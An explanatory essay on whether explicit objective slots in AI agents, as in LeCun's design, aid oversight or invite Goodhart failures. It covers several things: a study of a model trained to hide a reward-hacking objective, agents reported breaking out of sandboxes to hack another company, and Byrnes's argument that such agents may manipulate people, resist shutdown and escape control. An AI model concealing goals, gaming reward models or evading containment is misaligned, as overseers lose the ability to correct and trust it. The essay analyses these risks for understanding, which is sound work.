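# Explicit objectives in AI agents: easier to oversee, or better at optimizing the wrong thing?

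## What is an explicit objective slot?

An AI agent is a program that takes in observations, such as camera images or text, and chooses actions in response. Engineers have two broad ways to make it choose well. They can train it on many cases until each situation leads straight to a suitable action, or they can write down what counts as a good outcome and have the program search, every time it acts, for actions likely to bring that outcome about. In the second kind of agent, the written goal sits in an objective slot, a separate, identifiable part that people can replace. The agent's planner scores plans by the goal in this slot.

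Designs like this are older than modern machine learning. Control engineers have predicted the results of candidate actions since the 1950s, a method now called model-predictive control. Yann LeCun's *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), a position paper from his time as chief AI scientist at Meta, brought the design back into discussion. It proposes machines that learn more like animals and act by planning to minimize an explicit cost. Some people present this design as a safety feature, but in writing on AI risk, an agent that searches for the best way to maximize a stated objective has long been the standard example of a dangerous machine.

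### One decision, step by step

Picture a robot that carries parcels around a warehouse. Its owners give it one point for every parcel it delivers and take away five for every collision that its bumper sensor logs. (The robot and its numbers are invented. The parts are LeCun's.)

Cameras feed a perception module, which estimates the current state of the warehouse, including where the robot and the parcels are and who is standing in the aisle. A planner, which LeCun's paper calls the actor, proposes a sequence of actions. The world model, the part of an agent that predicts the results of actions, then works out step by step which states the sequence would lead to. The objective turns those predicted states into a single number. The planner changes the sequence, gets a new number, and repeats this until it stops finding improvements or runs out of time. The robot performs only the first action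 of the best sequence found, then repeats the whole procedure with new camera images, because predictions drift from reality and people move.

LeCun (2024), in *Objective-Driven AI*, a set of lecture slides, splits the number into two parts. A task cost measures how far the outcome is from the goal. Beside it stand guardrails, fixed costs or constraints meant to rule out harmful plans. Low numbers are good, so the planner solves

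$$a^{*} = \arg\min_{a_0,\dots,a_{T-1}} \Big[\, C_{\text{task}}(s_T) + \sum_{t=1}^{T} C_{\text{guard}}(s_t) \Big], \qquad s_{t+1} = \text{Pred}(s_t, a_t),$$

where $s_0$ is the estimated current state, $a_t$ the action at step $t$, $T$ the number of steps the planner looks ahead, and Pred the world model. The task cost looks at where the path ends. The guardrail cost adds up along the whole path, so a plan that finishes well but passes through a bad state on the way still pays for it. For the robot, $C_{\text{task}}$ is minus the number of parcels delivered by step $T$, and $C_{\text{guard}}$ is five times the number of collisions logged at that step.

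Suppose the planner is weighing three plans for the next few minutes, none of which could produce more than one collision.

| Plan | Parcels | Expected logged collisions | Average score | Worst-case score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main aisle at full speed | 3 | 0.4 | 1.0 | −2 |
| Main aisle, slowly | 2 | 0.05 | 1.75 | −3 |
| Wait until the aisle is empty | 1 | 0 | 1.0 | 1 |

A planner that goes by the average picks the slow run, while one that goes by the worst case waits. LeCun's slides allow either, and the written objective is the same in both cases, so the owners could not tell from reading it which behavior they would get.

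A planner also has to stop predicting at some point. A robot that looks a few minutes ahead will never find that a trip to the charging station is worthwhile, because the benefit comes after the last state it predicts. The usual remedy is a critic, a learned estimate of how well a situation will score in the long run. LeCun's critic trains on stored records of past states and the costs that followed them, and the full cost in his paper is the sum of this trainable part and a hard-wired "intrinsic" cost. So even in one of the most explicit designs anyone has proposed, a trained neural network produces part of the number that the planner minimizes.

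The owners want no collisions, but the objective they wrote penalizes only "logged" collisions, the ones the sensor registers. That makes it a proxy objective, meaning one that only approximates what its designers want. If the sensor misses soft bumps, a plan in which the robot nudges its way past people scores as well as one in which it goes around them, and it's quicker. When optimizing a proxy makes it diverge from what it stands for, the divergence is called a Goodhart effect.

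### The same score, used only in training

Suppose instead that the robot has no planner but is trained with the same score. It runs on a policy, a learned function from situations to actions. Its engineers run it through thousands of simulated shifts, score each one as parcels minus five times logged collisions, and adjust the network's weights to make actions that preceded high scores more likely. When they are satisfied, they copy the weights onto the robot without the scoring code. The score has shaped the weights, but nothing in the warehouse computes it. If the owners later decide that a collision should subtract fifty points instead of five, the planning robot can use the new penalty in its next decision, while the policy robot has to be retrained.

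Conjecture's *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, an essay from an AI safety company, borrows a pair of terms from statistics for this contrast. Direct optimization means searching for the best answer at the moment of acting, as the planner does. Amortized optimization means training a function on many cases so that it later produces answers without a fresh search; the expense of training spreads over all the later uses, hence the name. Chess shows the trade. A program that searches needs only the rules and a great deal of computing power to play as well as anyone likes, while a purely amortized player has to learn from millions of games but then picks its move in one cheap pass through a network. (Conjecture also argues that the two differ in how safe they are, which is a separate and more disputed matter.)

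Most real planners combine search with a learned policy. A search that starts from nothing spends nearly all its effort on hopeless plans, so engineers train a policy to suggest decent ones and let the planner improve on them. AlphaGo, Google's Go program, worked roughly this way. LeCun's paper describes the same method, in which a policy learns to imitate the answers of a compute-heavy planner and is then used either alone or as a starting point for the next search.

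A recent example is the small robot-control model in *LeWAM* (Fu, Siebert and colleagues, 2026), which can act directly from its learned policy or use that policy to plan. To plan, it draws a batch of candidate plans from the policy, predicts where each would lead, adjusts each one step by step to bring the predicted result closer to a goal image, and keeps the best, with a small penalty for straying far from what the policy suggested. When planning, it reached the goal in an average of 93.5% of trials across ten simulated tasks, compared with 50.9% for an earlier model that searched from a broad random start. On four of those tasks, it produced about 32 times as many plans per second. The two models also learned to represent the world differently, so the policy's suggestions can't account for the whole gap.

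In a mixture, the warehouse robot's score would be present at run time, but a policy would choose which plans get scored. If that policy never suggests waiting for the aisle to empty, the planner may well never score that option, however good it is.

The distinction can also blur if training produces a network that solves problems by searching through options, guided by an objective it learned. Researchers call such a network a mesa-optimizer. They have speculated that powerful mesa-optimizers are unlikely in a network that makes a single fixed-length pass from input to output, and easier to imagine in a model that can write notes and read them back. Language models that reason at length in text before answering do roughly this.

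### Readable, replaceable, maximized

The warehouse robot can have any one of three properties without the other two: people can read its objective, people can replace it, or something in the robot maximizes it. People who argue about explicit objectives often assume that these properties occur together.

If the policy robot's owners kept the scoring file from training, anyone could open it and see the five-point penalty, so the objective would be readable. But editing the file would not change the robot, and no part of the robot searches for high scores. The file also records only what the engineers rewarded, which may differ from what the policy learned.

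The next version of the policy takes one extra input, a list of 512 numbers that encodes the current job. Replacing the list switches the robot from restocking shelves to unloading a truck. The objective is replaceable, but nobody can tell what job the numbers stand for by looking at them, and the policy still does no search.

In the final version, the robot has a planner again, but the planner scores plans with a neural network that was trained on supervisors' ratings and sealed into a chip at the factory. The robot searches as hard as its processor allows for the plan the network scores highest. No one can read that objective in any useful sense, and no one on site can change it.

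An objective slot, as defined at the start, requires an objective that a planner uses and that people can replace. The objective can be easy or hard to read. It could be one line of arithmetic, which is readable, a photograph, which is fairly readable, or a network trained on ratings, which is hardly readable at all.

LeCun's own proposal doesn't fit the definition neatly. He wants the intrinsic cost to be immutable, closed to learning and to outside modification, to stop the agent from drifting into bad behavior. A module called the configurator can change the weighting of the cost's terms and the subgoals that the critic is set to, but people are involved in those changes only indirectly. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022), a company summary published ahead of the paper, listed "how to construct and train the configurator" among the things still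 to be worked out. So it was still undecided, at least in 2022, who would get to fill the slot.

### Working systems, and a borderline case

Robots with something close to an objective slot now exist. *V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025) trained a world model on over a million hours of internet video and then on under 62 hours of footage from robot arms. A person gives the arm a goal by supplying a photograph of how the scene should look at the end. The planner samples random actions, predicts the result of each, and keeps those whose predicted results are closest to the photograph. It then samples new actions similar to those it kept, and after several rounds the arm performs the best action found. In the timed tests, the planner ran ten rounds of 800 samples, which took 16 seconds per action, and it looked only one action ahead. The researchers therefore had to supply two intermediate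 photographs as well as the final one when the task was to pick up an object and put it somewhere else. The arm succeeded in 80% of trials with a cup and 65% with a box.

A person can easily read the goal photograph, but it is harder to understand what "closest" means, because the system measures distance between learned encodings of the two scenes and not between the images themselves. In one test that Assran and colleagues plotted, the correct move was 0.1 units along one axis, but the score was best at about 0.05. The quantity the planner optimized therefore differed measurably from the goal a person supplied. The difference did little harm because the system observes the scene again after every action, and in the reaching tests the arm ended up within 4 centimeters of its target.

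The same experiments tested Octo, an existing policy that the team retrained for comparison. Octo can also take a new goal as a photograph, but it maps the photograph and the camera view directly to actions, imitating recorded demonstrations, without searching for ways to reach the goal. It moved the cup successfully in 15% of trials and the box in 10%. The gap between Octo and the planning system is wide, but it is weak evidence about planning itself, because each of the two labs ran only ten trials per task and the systems differ in their training data and architecture.

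In *RoboJEPA*, Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026) scaled this approach up to a world model with 8 billion parameters, trained on data from 12 kinds of robot. The arm now works from a single goal photograph, without the intermediate ones. They varied the size of the world model and held the planner's settings fixed for each robot, apart from how far ahead it looked on harder tasks. With models of at least 2 billion parameters, the robot kept its gripper closed after grasping an object. With smaller ones, it often opened the gripper by accident and dropped the object. The goals and the search method were the same, so the difference in behavior came from the world models' predictions.

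Language-model agents are the borderline case. Someone types "deliver as many parcels as possible and avoid collisions" into the prompt, and the model starts issuing commands. The goal is easy to read and replace, but it is much less clear that anything maximizes it. In a conversation with Manyika published in *Learning Abstractions* (2026), LeCun says that "There's no search in a pure LLM" (a large language model). If so, the prompt is an input to a policy, much like Octo's photograph. LeCun says some newer systems do search: the model generates many candidate answers, and a separate network rates them and picks the best. That search uses the rating network's scores, so the prompt affects the choice only as far as the ratings reflect it. Experiments are needed to find out how a stated goal affects what these agents do in practice.

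One intuition is that people can inspect and correct an agent whose purpose is written down in one place. In his slides, LeCun promises systems that are controllable and safe "By design, not by fine-tuning", and his company, AMI Labs, describes agents that plan "subject to safety guardrails". The opposing intuition is that a machine built to find whatever scores highest will eventually find the gap between what people wrote and what they meant. People who hold this view often also worry about instrumental convergence, the claim that many different final goals give reasons for the same means, such as survival and resources. For example, a robot can't achieve its goal, whatever it is, if someone has switched it off. *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, a reply to the 2022 paper, grants that the design could lead to controllable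 AI, but only if somebody first solves a hard, open problem about the intrinsic cost.

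## What does a written objective let people check?

If the warehouse robot has an objective slot and drives into someone, its owners can examine each part of the decision separately. They can see whether the world model predicted a collision for the chosen plan, how the score added up, and whether the five-point penalty was too small compared with the points for three parcels. They can also rerun the decision with a penalty of fifty to find out whether the robot would have waited. With a trained policy, they have only camera images, motor commands and millions of numbers in between, and no obvious way to tell which of those numbers caused the collision.

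Because V-JEPA 2 has an explicit score, Assran and colleagues could plot it and see that it favored too short a movement. When Octo, the policy in the same tests, misses the cup, its engineers have little besides the miss itself to help them find the cause.

People can also check an agent before it acts. In his conversation with Manyika, LeCun describes an intelligent machine as having two components, one that checks whether a proposed output is good and another that searches for the best one. Engineers can test the checking component alone by giving it a hundred imagined situations and reading the scores. Because the planner produces a whole plan and a predicted result before the first action, a supervisor can review both and reject the plan.

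### Safe by construction

LeCun argues that explicit objectives can make AI systems safer, as well as easier to diagnose. In February 2026, he responded to a talk at the AI Impact Summit in Delhi by Yoshua Bengio, with whom he shared the 2018 Turing Award. By LeCun's account, Bengio had said that AI systems should make predictions without any goal. LeCun disagreed in a post that the personal blog entry *AI Development As Acceleration Stresses Institutional Wisdom* (2026) appears to copy in full. He wrote that no system can do anything useful without an objective, and that large language models are unsafe because they have none and merely emulate the people who wrote their training text. He wants systems that "can do nothing else but fulfilling the goals we give them", with guardrails that they must obey by construction.

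The argument is that a written guardrail applies even in situations nobody prepared for. Engineers make a language model behave well by training it on examples of good answers, but LeCun told Manyika that however many common questions they cover, "there's always a long tail" of prompts that they haven't. Good behavior might not carry over to those. An objective-driven system applies the guardrail to every decision, so its planner rejects any plan that breaks the rule, even if the system was never trained on a similar case.

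In a conference session summarized in Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI*, LeCun said the risk from such systems is comparable to that of airplanes, which careful engineering and regulation keep low.

LeCun has recently applied the same thinking to existing agents. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without anyone directing them to. "Those agents are doing exactly what they've been asked to do," LeCun told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*. He blamed "leaky and horribly designed" sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain the agents. On October 12, he told a forum in Seoul that better system architecture and safety engineering could control such risks, according to *图灵奖得主杨立昆：AI下一阶段突破将来自世界模型，失控风险可通过工程技术控制* (2026), a report on the Chinese financial site 金融界.

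The remark about the agents is awkward for him because, if they did exactly what people asked and still broke into another company's systems, then doing what people ask isn't enough to make an agent safe, and safety depends entirely on the guardrails. He could fairly answer that these agents had no guardrail in his sense. A rule such as "stay inside the sandbox", checked against every plan, would have stopped an agent that knew its plan led outside, but not one that mistook an outside server for part of the exercise.

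### Bengio's objection

Bengio replied that he objects to implicit, uncontrolled goals, a narrower position than the one LeCun attacked. LeCun had some reason to read him more broadly. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the UN's telecommunications agency, ITU, summarized Bengio's proposed "Scientist AI" as having "No Intentions or Goals". In an April 2026 interview with the podcast host Rob Wiblin, Bengio conceded that his own communication had caused part of the confusion. He said he had concentrated on predictors without hidden or implicit goals while the world was demanding agents with goals.

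He worries about where AI systems get their goals. He told the World Economic Forum (2026) that today's AIs "have goals that we did not put in", because deep learning is more like raising a young animal than writing a program. Fortune (2026) reported his related claim that systems optimizing for outcomes can develop hidden objectives, mislead users or resist shutdown.

Bengio and LeCun both distrust goals that nobody chose, but they disagree about the words "nothing else" in LeCun's post. An objective slot lets people verify that a certain objective is there and that the planner scores plans by it, but not that nothing else is steering the agent. The world model, the critic and any policy that suggests plans are also trained networks, so Bengio's worry about training applies to each of them. LeCun's post gives no argument that these networks are harmless.

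### Goals kept as text

Language-model agents offer another way to make a goal readable. The philosophers Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenic Kirk-Giannini think this makes catastrophe less likely. Their paper, *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe* (2023), considers programs that connect a language model to a memory, which holds the agent's observations, goals and plans as ordinary sentences. The program passes the relevant sentences to the model, the model writes the next plan, and the program stores it and carries it out.

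They compare this with reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. The designers may reward the wrong behavior, as the warehouse owners do when they penalize only logged collisions. The system may also learn a goal that matches the reward in training but not elsewhere, and nobody can read whatever goal it ends up with. They argue that an agent given its goal in English avoids much of this. Its owners can ask for careful deliveries without turning "careful" into a formula, because the model has already learned roughly what people mean by the word, and anyone can read the agent's plan in its memory.

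A goal written as a sentence has an advantage over a formula, because a person who asks for careful deliveries doesn't have to think of soft bumps in advance. But the sentence affects the agent only through the language model, whose workings nobody can read, so part of the old problem has moved from the goal to the model that interprets it. The model may also have tendencies that aren't written in the memory.

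It's also unclear how much of an agent's behavior the text explains. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Yanda Chen, Joe Benton and colleagues (2025) added hints about the answer to test questions and looked at cases where a hint changed a model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 about 39%. These models were answering quiz questions and had no stored goals to follow, so the result doesn't refute Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, but it undercuts the assumption that an agent's text shows its reasons.

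LeCun and the two philosophers therefore favor opposite designs for much the same reason, which is that people can find the goal in each. LeCun's planner must score plans by its objective, but that objective may be a poor match for what people want. A language agent's written goal may describe what people want very well, but nothing forces the agent to follow it.

### Searching for an objective that nobody can read

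We can gauge how useful a readable goal is by seeing how much work it takes to discover a goal that isn't written down. Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic ran such a test in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They gave a language model a secret objective, then asked teams who knew nothing about it to work out what was wrong with the model.

The secret involved reward models, the networks that companies use to score a language model's answers during training. The researchers trained the model on invented documents describing flaws in these networks, such as giving higher scores to recipes containing chocolate. Then they trained it to exploit some of the flaws but not others. The model also exploited the flaws it had only read about, which suggests it had learned something more general than a list of habits, roughly "do whatever reward models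 rate highly". The researchers also trained it not to reveal this when questioned.

Four teams tried to find the model's objective. Three had the model's weights and training data, and all three found the objective, using a mix of searches through the data, deliberately misleading prompts, and tools that pick out meaningful patterns in the network's internal activity. The fourth team could only talk to the model, as an ordinary customer would, and failed.

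The result is encouraging about audits, but it also shows how much work they take. Several teams of specialists with full access had to reconstruct an objective that would have been a line in a file if it had been stored in an objective slot. The test was also easier in one respect than a real case would be, because the training data contained documents that came close to describing the objective. Nobody would have written such documents about a goal that arose by accident.

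Abhay Sheshadri and colleagues (2026) took the method further in *AuditBench*, a set of 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviors that it doesn't disclose when asked directly. The auditor is an AI agent, which the researchers gave different investigative tools. Some tools that worked well in isolation helped the agent little in practice. Auditing for unwritten goals is therefore still hard, which is a reason to write them down.

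### Reading the goal and foreseeing the plan

A beginner can know that a chess program's goal is to checkmate the opponent and still have no idea what it will play. The move also depends on the position, the rules and a long search that the beginner can't do in his head. Similarly, the warehouse owners can read their one-line scoring formula without knowing which plan will score highest, because that depends on what the world model predicts and which plans the planner tries.

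Engineers can still learn something in advance by running the planner on a few thousand simulated shifts and looking at the plans it picks. This is worth doing, and the results are easier to interpret when every plan comes with an itemized score. But engineers also test trained policies in simulators, and with either method they learn only about the cases they tried.

LeCun's guardrails are supposed to close this gap, since nobody needs to foresee the plan if every plan must respect the rule. Whether that's true depends first on the kind of guardrail. If it is a penalty in the score, as in the formula from his slides, a plan that breaks the rule can still score highest, and the warehouse robot will choose a plan that is sure to cause a collision whenever it delivers more than five extra parcels. "Must abide" describes only a hard constraint, where the planner discards any plan that breaks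 the rule, no matter how many parcels it would deliver.

Even a hard constraint applies to predictions. Write $\hat{s}$ for the course of events that the world model predicts for a plan, and $s$ for what actually happens. Let $C$ be the number of collisions that the sensor logs, and $H$ the number that people care about, soft bumps included. Then

$$H(s) = C(\hat{s}) + \big[\,C(s) - C(\hat{s})\,\big] + \big[\,H(s) - C(s)\,\big].$$

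The planner can hold down only $C(\hat{s})$. The first bracket is the world model's mistake, and the second is whatever the sensor misses.

Imagine that the robot's world model learned from quiet night shifts, and that the owners forbid any plan with more than 0.05 expected logged collisions. For the full-speed run at midday, the model predicts 0.02, so the plan is allowed. The true figure is 0.4 logged collisions, plus another 0.2 soft bumps that no sensor registers. Put into the equation, that gives

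$$0.6 = 0.02 + 0.38 + 0.20.$$

The robot has fully complied with its guardrail, but the expected number of collisions is thirty times what the planner predicted. This error also distorts the comparison between plans. The full-speed run appears to score 2.9 and the slow run, with perhaps 0.01 predicted collisions, 1.95. By the owners' formula, their true averages are 1.0 and 1.75, so the slow run is better.

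LeCun's claim still has some substance. It replaces a vague question about whether the robot will behave with two errors that engineers can measure separately. They can compare predicted collisions with logged ones, and logged collisions with workers' reports. Aviation works somewhat like that, but the comparison holds only if both errors are small for the plans the robot will choose, and writing the rule down doesn't make them small.

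### The drives in LeCun's cost module

LeCun's 2022 paper describes a richer objective than the simple one with a faulty sensor discussed so far. Its intrinsic cost module measures the agent's momentary "discomfort", and the suggested ingredients include low battery, physical overload, dangerous heat, the company of people, their praise, their joy or pain, and curiosity. Anyone could read that list, and Steve Byrnes, who works full-time on what such a module should contain, examined it closely in *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*. He thinks an agent built this way would probably try to escape human control.

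He starts with hunger, pain and curiosity. Suppose an agent has a drive to keep its battery charged and works out that people might decide not to recharge it. It then has a reason to sweet-talk them or, better, to make sure it can recharge without asking. Pain works the same way, because people might cause it or fail to prevent it. An agent that seeks novelty has a reason to make sure nobody can restrict it to dull work. An agent can have these incentives without a hostile goal, as long as it has a drive that people could frustrate and a planner that can predict this.

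Byrnes has two objections to simply deleting those three drives. The first is that the system may need curiosity to learn at all. LeCun seems to agree that curiosity matters, since he told Manyika that future systems should be able to tell when they can't reliably predict an action's outcome, then take the action and learn from the result. The second objection is instrumental convergence, which applies just as well to useful goals such as designing a better solar cell.

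Another possible reply is that people have hunger, pain and curiosity and still make good colleagues, but Byrnes says they also have kindness, friendship and respect for norms. Sociopaths, he says, show how people behave with the first set of drives but not the second. Treating a sociopath well doesn't make him kind, though he may cooperate as long as it benefits him.

The argument applies to machines far more capable than today's. A robot that looks a few minutes ahead, with a world model of shelves and parcels, can't work out that its owners might stop charging it. To do so, an agent would need a world model that covers people's decisions and either a long horizon or a critic that reflects distant consequences. LeCun hopes to build these abilities, though, and according to Digital Watch he thinks human-level AI is possible within five to ten years.

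LeCun's list includes social drives, and Byrnes focuses mostly on these. The paper describes them in only a few phrases, so he says he is guessing how an engineer would implement them. In his version, people watch frames of the robot's video and rate from 1 to 10 whether the robot is interacting with humans, whether those nearby feel joy, whether it is in human company, whether someone is praising it, and whether someone is in pain. A weighted average of these ratings, in which pain counts negatively, gives each frame a score. Engineers train a neural network to predict this score for new frames, freeze its weights, and put it into the intrinsic cost.

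Byrnes then describes a scene that the network might rate as close to perfect. The AI has strapped people into beds and put them on drips of morphine and heroin, and in their delirium they keep thanking it. The AI has company and interaction, it is surrounded by joy and praise, and nobody is in pain. Byrnes says that nothing in the design gives a strong reason to expect that the AI won't do something like this, though he doesn't say that it inevitably would.

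Byrnes's more technical point concerns generalization, which is how a trained network behaves on inputs unlike those it learned from. The design relies on generalization twice, because the prosociality network has to rate scenes that its human labelers never saw, and the critic has to estimate the long-run cost of plans unlike any in the agent's past. Networks often make mistakes in such cases, and Byrnes argues that the agent's own search for plans steers it toward those mistakes.

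An agent that gets good scores from the prosociality network for watching films of happy people might begin making its own films. While adjusting the settings, it might find textures that push the score extremely high, though no person would see anything joyful in them. The critic has the same weakness with plans. When an agent considers a very wide range of options, including inventions nobody has tried, any option that the critic wrongly rates as good goes to the top of the list. The agent's designers would call that an error in the critic, but the agent can't tell it from a brilliant idea.

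If Byrnes is right, a searching agent tends to pick plans for which the bracketed terms in the collision equation are large, so those terms don't behave like random noise. His argument is strongest here because it needs no assumption about hunger or self-preservation. Working out how large the effect gets requires the mathematics of Goodhart effects. The example of the drugged patients is weaker because it depends on a rubric Byrnes wrote himself, and a designer could add a question about whether people are free to leave. But someone would then have to think of the next such case while the agent keeps searching.

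LeCun comes closest to an answer in an older online debate, which the French site Parlons Futur reposted. He wrote that if a super-intelligent AI ever threatened people, they could build a second one with equal resources whose only purpose was to disable the first. He argued that the second AI would almost certainly succeed, for the same reason that a virus can kill a person far more intelligent than itself. This plan would apply after the safe design had failed, and the second AI would also need a well-chosen objective.

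*얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* (박, 2026) reports a different reassurance that LeCun gave in Seoul: AI evolves gradually across many fields, so no system will suddenly appear and dominate humanity. This bears on Byrnes's problem, because gradual progress would let engineers see small failures of a cost module before large ones. Byrnes expects less from early warnings. He argues that engineers couldn't simply patch even a reproducible failure, because nobody knows how to make networks robust against inputs that someone or something has chosen to fool them. Neither man can point to an experiment with a full cost module.

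### When the slot holds a neural network

The five questions behind the prosociality score are clear, but the planner scores plans with a network trained to imitate the answers, and that network is as hard to read as the warehouse robot's sealed chip. The planner's owners have to reconstruct its objective from training data and test inputs, much as the Anthropic teams did.

Unlike those teams, the agent's owners know which network holds the objective, and that network outputs a single number for every input. This lets them test it on strange scenes, or search for scenes that it scores far too high, before any planner uses it. How much this protects them depends on whether they search better than the agent does. If the agent can consider plans that its owners can't imagine, they will miss errors that the agent finds.

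The world models that LeCun favors predict a learned summary of the scene rather than an image, and he told Manyika that the summary is meant to leave out details the system can't predict. A rule such as "keep a meter away from people" therefore needs a component that finds people and distances in the summary, usually another trained network. However clearly the rule is worded, a guardrail that relies on the summary can't penalize a plan that would hit a hand reaching unexpectedly into the aisle if the summary has left out the hand.

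## Why can optimizing a stated objective harder make outcomes worse?

Byrnes argues that an agent's search steers it toward mistakes in its score. This happens whenever someone ranks many options by an imperfect score and takes the top one, as a planner does, so the argument doesn't depend on the drives he describes or on neural networks. The harm depends on what the errors look like.

Goodhart effects are named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who warned that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it". Manheim and Garrabrant quote him in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018) and distinguish several ways this can happen, the simplest of which requires only random error in the score.

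### The best of n plans

Suppose the warehouse robot's planner compares $n$ plans. Each has a true value $V$, which is how good its owners would think it was if they knew everything. The planner sees only the score

$$U = V + X,$$

where $X$ is an error that could come from the world model, the sensor or the formula. Let $V$ and $X$ both follow a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with average 0 and standard deviation 1. Let them also be independent, so that knowing how good a plan is tells nobody how wrong its score is.

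The score then also follows a bell curve, with standard deviation $\sqrt{2}$. The largest of 10, 100 or 1,000 draws from a standard normal distribution averages about 1.54, 2.51 or 3.24, and multiplying by $\sqrt{2}$ gives the winner's expected score. Value and error have the same distribution, so by symmetry each accounts for half of that expected score.

| Plans compared | Winner's expected score | Part that is error | True value |
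|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 2.3 |

The chosen plan turns out, on average, half as good as its score, so the owners will tend to be disappointed. Their disappointment grows as the planner searches more, but the chosen plan also gets better, so they still have good reason to let it search.

Under these assumptions, searching harder gives diminishing returns but never makes outcomes worse, even when the scores are noisier. If the errors have a standard deviation of 3, only a tenth of the winner's score is real value. The best of 1,000 plans then scores about 10.2 but is worth about 1.0, which is less than the 3.2 that a perfect score would deliver but still better than a random pick.

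### Rare but enormous errors

Thomas and Kwa (2023), in *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, explain why optimizing harder is less risky when both the quality of plans and the errors in scoring them follow a bell curve. Extreme values on a bell curve become rare very quickly. Among plans at least four standard deviations above average, fewer than 1% are at least five above. A plan with a very high total score is therefore most likely to be a fairly good plan with a fairly large error.

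Now suppose the errors have a heavy tail, so very large errors are rare but much more common than under a bell curve. For example, if the chance that a plan's error exceeds $x$ is $1/x^2$, one plan in 100 gets more than 10 undeserved points, one in 10,000 gets more than 100, and one in a million gets more than 1,000. True values still follow the bell curve, so even the best of a million plans is worth only about 4.9.

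When the planner compares a million plans, the largest error will be around 1,000 and typically hundreds of points ahead of the next largest. Differences in quality of a few points can't affect the outcome, so the plan with the largest error wins. Because errors are independent of quality, that plan is on average no better than one picked at random. With only ten plans, the largest error is often around 4, so quality still affects which plan wins. The winner's true value therefore rises at first as the planner compares more plans, then falls back toward the average.

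Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove when this happens. They don't take the best of $n$ plans but accept any plan whose score is at least $t$, then let $t$ grow without limit. If $V$ and $X$ are independent and $V$ has a finite average, the accepted plans' expected value falls back to the overall average when

$$\lim_{x\to\infty}\frac{\Pr(X_1+X_2>x)}{\Pr(X>x)}=2 \quad\text{and}\quad \lim_{t\to\infty}\frac{t^{p}\,\Pr(V>t)}{\Pr(X>t)}=0 \ \text{ for some } p>1.$$

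Here $X_1$ and $X_2$ are two independent errors. Under the left-hand condition, when the sum of two errors is huge, it is almost always because one of them is huge by itself. The right-hand condition requires huge errors to be far more common than equally huge true values.

They also prove an optimistic counterpart, in which the accepted plans' expected value grows without limit. It assumes that true value has no upper limit and that $\Pr(X>t+1)/\Pr(X>t)$ goes to zero as $t$ grows, as it does for bell-curve errors. Neither theorem covers errors with an exactly exponential tail, where that ratio settles at a constant between zero and one.

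These results assume infinitely strict selection, and a real planner stops well short of that. Suppose the robot's scores are exact except for a software fault that adds 20 points to one plan in 1,000. This meets the optimistic condition because the error can't exceed 20. The true value of the top-scoring plan averages 1.5 with 10 plans, 2.3 with 100, 1.4 with 1,000, and 1.5 with 10,000. As the planner compares more plans, it becomes more likely that one of them triggers the fault, and that plan wins whatever its quality. The average rises again only when there are many faulty plans to choose among, and it takes more than 50,000 plans to get back to the average reached with 100. So searching harder can make outcomes worse over the range that a planner actually uses, even when it is harmless in the limit.

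### Measuring the pressure

The number of plans tried is a crude measure of optimization pressure, because some methods reach high scores without trying plans one by one. Researchers often use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence instead, which measures how much the distribution of chosen plans differs from that of typical plans.

For the best of $n$, the formula is short. Describe each plan by $q$, the share of all plans that score lower. For a random plan, $q$ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, while for the winner of $n$ its density is $nq^{n-1}$. If no plans tie, the divergence is

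$$\int_0^1 nq^{n-1}\log\!\big(nq^{n-1}\big)\,dq = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}.$$

That gives 1.4 nats (the unit for natural logarithms) for 10 plans, 3.6 for 100 and 5.9 for 1,000. Each further tenfold increase in the number of plans adds only about 2.3.

Companies that train a language model against a reward network often penalize this divergence, hoping to keep the model's output close to the kind of text the network rates reliably. Kwa and colleagues show that this can fail when the network's errors have a heavy tail. The model can then reach an arbitrarily high average reward with almost no divergence, while its answers get no better.

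With the $1/x^2$ errors, a process produces errors above 1,000 once in a million tries. Changing it to produce them once in a hundred tries raises the average score by about 20, but the divergence is only 0.08, far less than for the best of ten. If the score were standard normal, a divergence of 0.08 could raise the average by at most 0.4. So a small measured distance from normal behavior is reassuring only if someone knows something about how the errors are distributed.

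In the same paper, the researchers looked for heavy tails in two open reward networks. When a Llama chat model generated 16,000 short texts, the larger network's ratings roughly followed a bell curve. The researchers then used an optimization method to search for strings of text with extreme ratings. The highest-rated string they found scored 2.24, against a typical 0.33, but it was so improbable that using it even 1% of the time would raise the average rating by about 0.02 and produce a divergence of more than 13. This is evidence against heavy tails, though only for two fairly small networks, and nobody can search all the possible strings.

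### Ending up worse than the start

In the theorems so far, "catastrophic" means no better than no selection. A commenter on Thomas and Kwa's post objected that this isn't very bad, since it's where everyone started. Thomas and Kwa replied that they had borrowed the word from the machine-learning term "catastrophic forgetting", and that the outcome can't be worse than average when errors are independent of value. If errors and value are related, the outcome can be worse than average.

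The independence assumption is hard to defend. Another commenter pointed out that smiling faces usually mean people are happy, but not in a world full of lifelike dummies. An optimizer that could build such dummies would run into errors like those Byrnes describes, which don't resemble random noise.

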